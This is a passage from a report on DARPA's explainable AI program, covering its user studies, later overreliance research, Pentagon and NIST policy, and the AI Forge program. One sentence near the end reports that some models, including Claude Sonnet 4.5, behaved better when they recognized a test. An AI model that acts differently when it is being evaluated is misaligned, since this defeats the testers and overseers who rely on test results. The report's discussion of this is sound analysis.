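The Rutgers team treated explanation as teaching. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, worked with a network that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. To explain a diagnosis, their method picks four X-rays from the training data: one correct and one incorrect example of each possible answer. It chooses the set most likely to lead a learner to the network's diagnosis:

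$$P_T(D\mid\Theta)\propto P_L(\Theta\mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

$D$ is a set of four examples and $\Theta$ is the network's diagnosis. $P_L(\Theta\mid D)$ is the probability that a simulated learner, trained only on those examples, reaches the same diagnosis. $P_T(D)$ restricts the choice to sets with the required mix of right and wrong cases.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student predicted the network's diagnosis correctly in six of eight cases on average. But they first saw a map of how likely the network rated a collapsed lung at each location, and the network bases its diagnosis on those same values. A participant could therefore do well by reading the map, without learning anything from the examples.

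In the test of trust, each participant saw 16 more X-rays with the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. The network was wrong on half of them, far more often than in normal use. Participants certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. The explanations may not have caused this apparent calibration of trust. Adding the four examples to the map made no reliable difference, and every participant had explanations, so there was no comparison without them. Participants could also read X-rays themselves, and they mostly certified the network when they agreed with its diagnosis. They agreed with it in 16 of the 25 cases where they certified the network despite a wrong diagnosis.

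The Berkeley team tried letting users correct the system. The self-driving system in Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, describes what it sees in words and learns from human advice how to respond. Turek reported that such advice made the car safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone, but neither he nor the managers' retrospective gives the number of users or the size of the effect. More trust may be appropriate if the car is safer, but it does not show that users know when the car will fail.

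### The program's takeaways

Turek's slides summarize the user studies in six takeaways. The slides cite an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the program ended, although the finding about advice is based partly on a 2020 paper.

The first takeaway is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. However, when the psychology team interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, in *Explainable AI*). The interviewees also wanted to know how a system fails and misleads, and to be able to ask engineers they trusted.

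| Takeaway | Published evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Users prefer AI that explains its decisions | Hoffman and colleagues found that only about half of 18 professionals always wanted explanations or needed better ones | Mixed, and preference is not performance |
| Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough | In Anderson and colleagues' game, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly at four of 14 turns | Plausible, with better support from later experiments |
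| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases | An earlier Rutgers study found that saliency maps helped non-experts spot errors, while examples helped them recognize correct answers | Mixed, since it depends on the kind of explanation |
| The effort of reading explanations can hurt performance | People with both explanations did worst at three turns of the Oregon State game and often ran out of time | Moderate, from one game |
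| Measures can change over time | The psychology team recommended measuring trust repeatedly, but Anderson and colleagues saw no improvement in predictions over 14 turns | Weak, and more a warning about method than a finding |
| Taking advice raises trust more than explaining does | Turek reports the Berkeley result without numbers | Hard to judge, and about trust rather than calibration |

The takeaway about wrong answers matters most for safety, because an explanation that exposes errors is a safeguard. Later research shows that explanations often fail to expose errors.

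### Later experiments on overreliance

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a much larger medical test in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from an AI that read chest X-rays. Without the AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased version lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps to explain its diagnoses reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

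In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers. This supports DARPA's takeaway about difficult tasks and adds a reason for it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking.

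Another way to reduce overreliance is to make users think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs, including one that asked people to decide first, worked better than ordinary explanations. People liked the most effective designs least. In After-Action Review for AI, users also make a prediction first, although the Oregon State researchers did not test that step separately.

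Studies that pool many experiments suggest that explanations have little effect, on average, on how well people perform with AI. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better with explainable AI than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only its answers. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference. These averages may include both helpful and harmful explanations, so they are a reason not to add explanations by default, but particular designs may still be worth testing.

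### Who uses the program's measures

The program has most clearly influenced this research through its psychology team's methods. Two recent studies that cite these methods also show their limits. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites both DARPA's program and the team's work on measuring satisfaction, and uses similar questions. In the study, 189 people chose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim Social Security benefits. One group received useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received empty explanations, which said only that the recommended age would bring the most money, and a third received none.

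On a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. Only the difference between the useful and empty groups was statistically significant on this measure, and those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. The calculator behind the AI's answers was always right, so the experiment tested learning, not overreliance. The result is still a good reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction alone, and the psychology team had warned that satisfied users may understand very little.

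The prediction task has lasted better. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues call the psychology team's work perhaps the most widely cited on evaluating explanations. They had 69 people predict the moves of an AI playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. They then used the AI's own scoring to measure how much worse each predicted move was than the real one, instead of simply marking predictions right or wrong.

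One version of the game listed the AI's five best options at its previous move. More than a third of the people who had this list praised it. The list helped them predict the AI's moves while the situation stayed much the same. But when the latest move changed the situation, people kept choosing from the outdated list and predicted worse than those who had never seen it. Scoring predictions only as right or wrong would have hidden most of this.

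### Explanations from language models

Language models can easily write a fluent, persuasive justification for almost any answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give a reader something to check, which fits the maze experiments. Contradictions are a less dependable safeguard, because a better model may contradict itself less often and still be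 wrong.

### Few researchers test explanations on people

Most explainability researchers did not adopt the program's practice of testing explanations on users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting tests on people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run such a test. Suh had expected 30% to 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the defense research center where the team works.

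The true share of papers with user studies is probably higher, because the search would miss any study that the abstract described in other words. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 explainable AI papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested its method with users.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. The psychology team's questionnaires have not become a standard. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of user studies, still calls for researchers to develop validated questionnaires.

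## Explainability in US defense policy, from the Pentagon's principles to AI Forge

While the XAI teams were running their studies, the Pentagon and other federal agencies began to write explainability into their AI policies. Some links between the program and later policy are documented transfers of software, money or people. In other cases, officials asked for much the same thing as Gunning without saying where they got the idea. This shared language is weak evidence of influence, since many people wanted understandable AI by then. In some cases, no connection has been shown.

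### What the policies ask for

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, almost three years into the XAI program. The principle closest to explainability, "traceable", commits the department to developing and deploying AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

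The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed the principles a few months earlier. Its *AI Principles* (2019) called only for "technical experts" to have this understanding. The department changed that to "relevant personnel", which can include an operator or an analyst, and so moved closer to Gunning's interest in users. But the principle doesn't require a system to give a reason for a particular output, so a team could probably satisfy it with good training and documentation for a black box.

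The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was more demanding in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It said that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, in a form its intended users can understand. The explanation should accurately reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough. This last principle resembles Gunning's question about when a system fails. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a guide for organizations that build or use AI, lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

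Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force than NIST's guidance. The 2023 revision requires that AI in weapons be consistent with the 2020 principles and that interfaces be "readily understandable to trained operators". The department had already used that phrase in the 2012 version, almost four years before Gunning called for proposals, though it resembles his language.

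America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, concedes that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* (2025) notes that the plan is not an executive order and only recommends actions.

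None of these passages mentions the XAI program.

| Document | Force | Link to the XAI program |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI ethical principles (2020) | Department policy | Shared language |
| NIST's four principles (2021) | Voluntary | Shared language |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | No shown connection |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 revision) | Binding within the department | No shown connection, and the closest wording is older than the program |
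| AI Action Plan (2025) | Recommendation | Shared language |

The Department of Defense reaffirmed the ethical principles in a 2021 memo, and they remained in place after the administration changed in 2025. The Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon keep refining its Responsible AI toolkits, which put the principles into practice. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, but not references to explainability.

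The emphasis changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. He redefined responsible AI around models free from ideological "tuning" and company rules that limit lawful military use. He did not formally revoke the 2020 principles, but they now have less influence. Directive 3000.09 was still in force early that year, when OpenAI published terms from its Pentagon contract that cited the 2023 version.

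### The XAI Toolkit

The clearest documented transfer from the program is the Explainable AI Toolkit, which the company Kitware develops and has made open source. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) traces the toolkit to the XAI program and a further year of development. The toolkit then went to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon program that builds software for testing AI models.

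The toolkit draws saliency maps for computer-vision models, including object detectors, which mark each vehicle or person in a picture with a box. One of its methods, D-RISE, adapts RISE, the random-masking method from the program's Boston University researchers, to detectors. It runs the detector on thousands of masked copies of the picture and compares every new box $j$ with the original detection $t$:

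$$s(t,j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\cos(P_t,P_j)\cdot O_j$$

The first term measures how much the two boxes, $L_t$ and $L_j$, overlap. The second measures how similar the detector's class probabilities are for the two boxes, and $O_j$ is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object. The best score for each masked copy becomes the weight of its mask, and the weighted masks add up to the saliency map. Areas that must stay visible for the detector to find the vehicle are bright on the map. Because D-RISE needs only the detector's outputs, a government tester could use it on a contractor's model without access to its internals.

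JATIC also uses a second Kitware toolkit, which alters images in ways a real sensor might, to test when a model fails. Kitware was exploring how to combine the two toolkits so that a saliency map would help explain such a failure. In November 2024, Kitware reported a new one-year, $2.2 million award to maintain and develop both.

JATIC is meant for testers across the department. Kitware names no fielded system that depends on the toolkit, and wrote in 2024 that the program was still trying to move its tools into "more operational environments". Later use is hard to judge from outside. The office that ran JATIC became the Super Intelligence Office in 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the new office to publish more, as its predecessor did.

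The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also knew of Gunning's program. Its notice *XAI* (2022), posted a year after the program ended, repeats the original goals almost word for word, including that soldiers should "appropriately trust" their machine partners. The notice does not describe any results from the program or any use of them.

### AI Forge

DARPA returned to explainability in June 2026 with AI Forge, a program it launched with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Interpretability is one of the program's research areas. The launch notice, *AI Forge* (2026), describes the program as a way to fund security research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial use.

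The research agenda came partly from a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* report cites the Action Plan's recommendation and sets five interpretability challenges:

- Scale up causal methods, which test what a model's internal parts do by changing them, so that operators can predict how a model will behave under stress and audit its decisions.
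- Find the root cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
- Automate explanations across text, images, audio and other sensor data, and keep checking that they are accurate.
- Trace how an AI agent sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory, so that operators can see why it took a sequence of actions.
- Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research beyond the level of human experts.

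Work on the first challenge would require access to a model's weights, or at least to its internal activity. The second suits a military that buys closed models from companies. The last has less to do with explanation, and the organizers have since moved it to a separate area called AI assurance.

Much of this list resembles the goals of Gunning's program. DARPA still wants explanations suited to "distinct user roles" and operators who know when a system will fail. It now also wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision. DARPA also warns that automated explanation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much.

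| | Gunning's program | AI Forge's interpretability work |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | End users | Operators and other personnel, according to role |
| Systems | Mostly image classifiers, vehicles and game-playing agents | Frontier models and AI agents |
| Evidence of success | Users understand the system and rely on it appropriately | Mission-relevant benchmarks, testable causes and continuous verification |
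| Typical project | Four years, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per technical team per year | Up to one year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more |

DARPA's interpretability challenges do not require researchers to test explanations on users, and they have no counterpart to the XAI program's psychology team. This is a serious omission, because a faithful explanation can still leave an operator confused or overconfident. One-year projects also leave little time to build a method, recruit military users and run an experiment.

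The AI Forge report and launch notice mention neither the XAI program nor Gunning, so AI Forge's link to XAI is shared language within one agency. All seven universities that led XAI teams are among AI Forge's participants, but the list has 129 institutions, so this overlap is weak evidence that anyone carried the earlier work forward.

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, called AI Forge a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. They shared the program manager's letter on LessWrong as *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026).

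In a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute and to accept that results would be shared, preferably as open-source software. It received nearly 130 responses. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, each university may submit one proposal per cycle, a governing council invites some teams to pitch, and the winners have 12 months before they demonstrate their results.

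The budget cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million per project, half the maximum DARPA had advertised. GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists that cycle as closed, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists only two interpretability challenges, predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them. Both focus on diagnosis rather than on helping a user judge a single answer.

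### An unsolved problem or new systems

DARPA's return to explainability could mean that the XAI program failed to solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* supports this reading. According to the memo, the most advanced systems are still black boxes, even to their developers, and agencies including DARPA should fund interpretability research. The memo does not mention that DARPA had already spent four years on explainable AI.

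The other reading is that the AI systems changed. Gunning's teams mostly explained why a system gave a picture a certain label or made a certain move in a game. DARPA now wants to know why an agent took a long series of actions, perhaps after earlier events had changed its memory or plans, and a saliency map for one image can't explain that.

Each reading fits some of the challenges. Tracing failures in long-running agents is largely a new problem, and it would be unfair to blame the XAI program for leaving it open. Unfaithful explanations are an old problem. When the Berkeley team's second network wrote a fluent sentence about a woodpecker's plumage, that did not prove the first network had used the plumage. DARPA also complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, without establishing what caused the decision, which was already a weakness of many methods the XAI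 teams used.

### Explanation or testing

Some researchers doubt that explanations are what users need. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that doctors should rely on rigorous validation of medical AI instead of explanations of individual decisions. The argument also applies to the military, because an operator under fire has little time to study a heat map but can use a system with a known error rate in similar conditions. The experiments on overreliance also support this argument, since explanations often made people accept wrong answers.

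The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that explainability in military AI mainly helps the people who design and troubleshoot a system, and matters much less to those who use it in the field. He also warns that an explainable system may seem less prone to mistakes than it is. Pentagon policy already tends to favor testing. The weapons passage in OpenAI's contract terms cites Directive 3000.09 for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" and does not require explanations.

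Testing has limits of its own, especially for rare failures. Suppose a system's true failure rate is $p$ and testers run $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need a clean run long enough to satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The result holds only under conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. A significant update to the model can also make the old results unreliable. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, have behaved better when they recognized a test, so even a long run without failures could mislead.

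An explanation can help here by showing testers what to test. Testing the husky classifier on thousands of photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass would never expose its flaw. A single saliency map could lead testers to try a photograph of a husky in snow, which would confirm or rule out the flaw. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, or even certain to be right, because testers can check it this way.

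This is a good reply for test engineers, who have time to follow up a clue, but it is less helpful to the analyst Gunning described, who has to decide whether to endorse a single recommendation. She needs to know whether the software is wrong this time, and an error rate only measures how often it is wrong. A well-tested confidence score might serve her better than an explanation if the new case resembles those used in testing. Otherwise, she needs some way to check the recommendation against evidence she can see herself.
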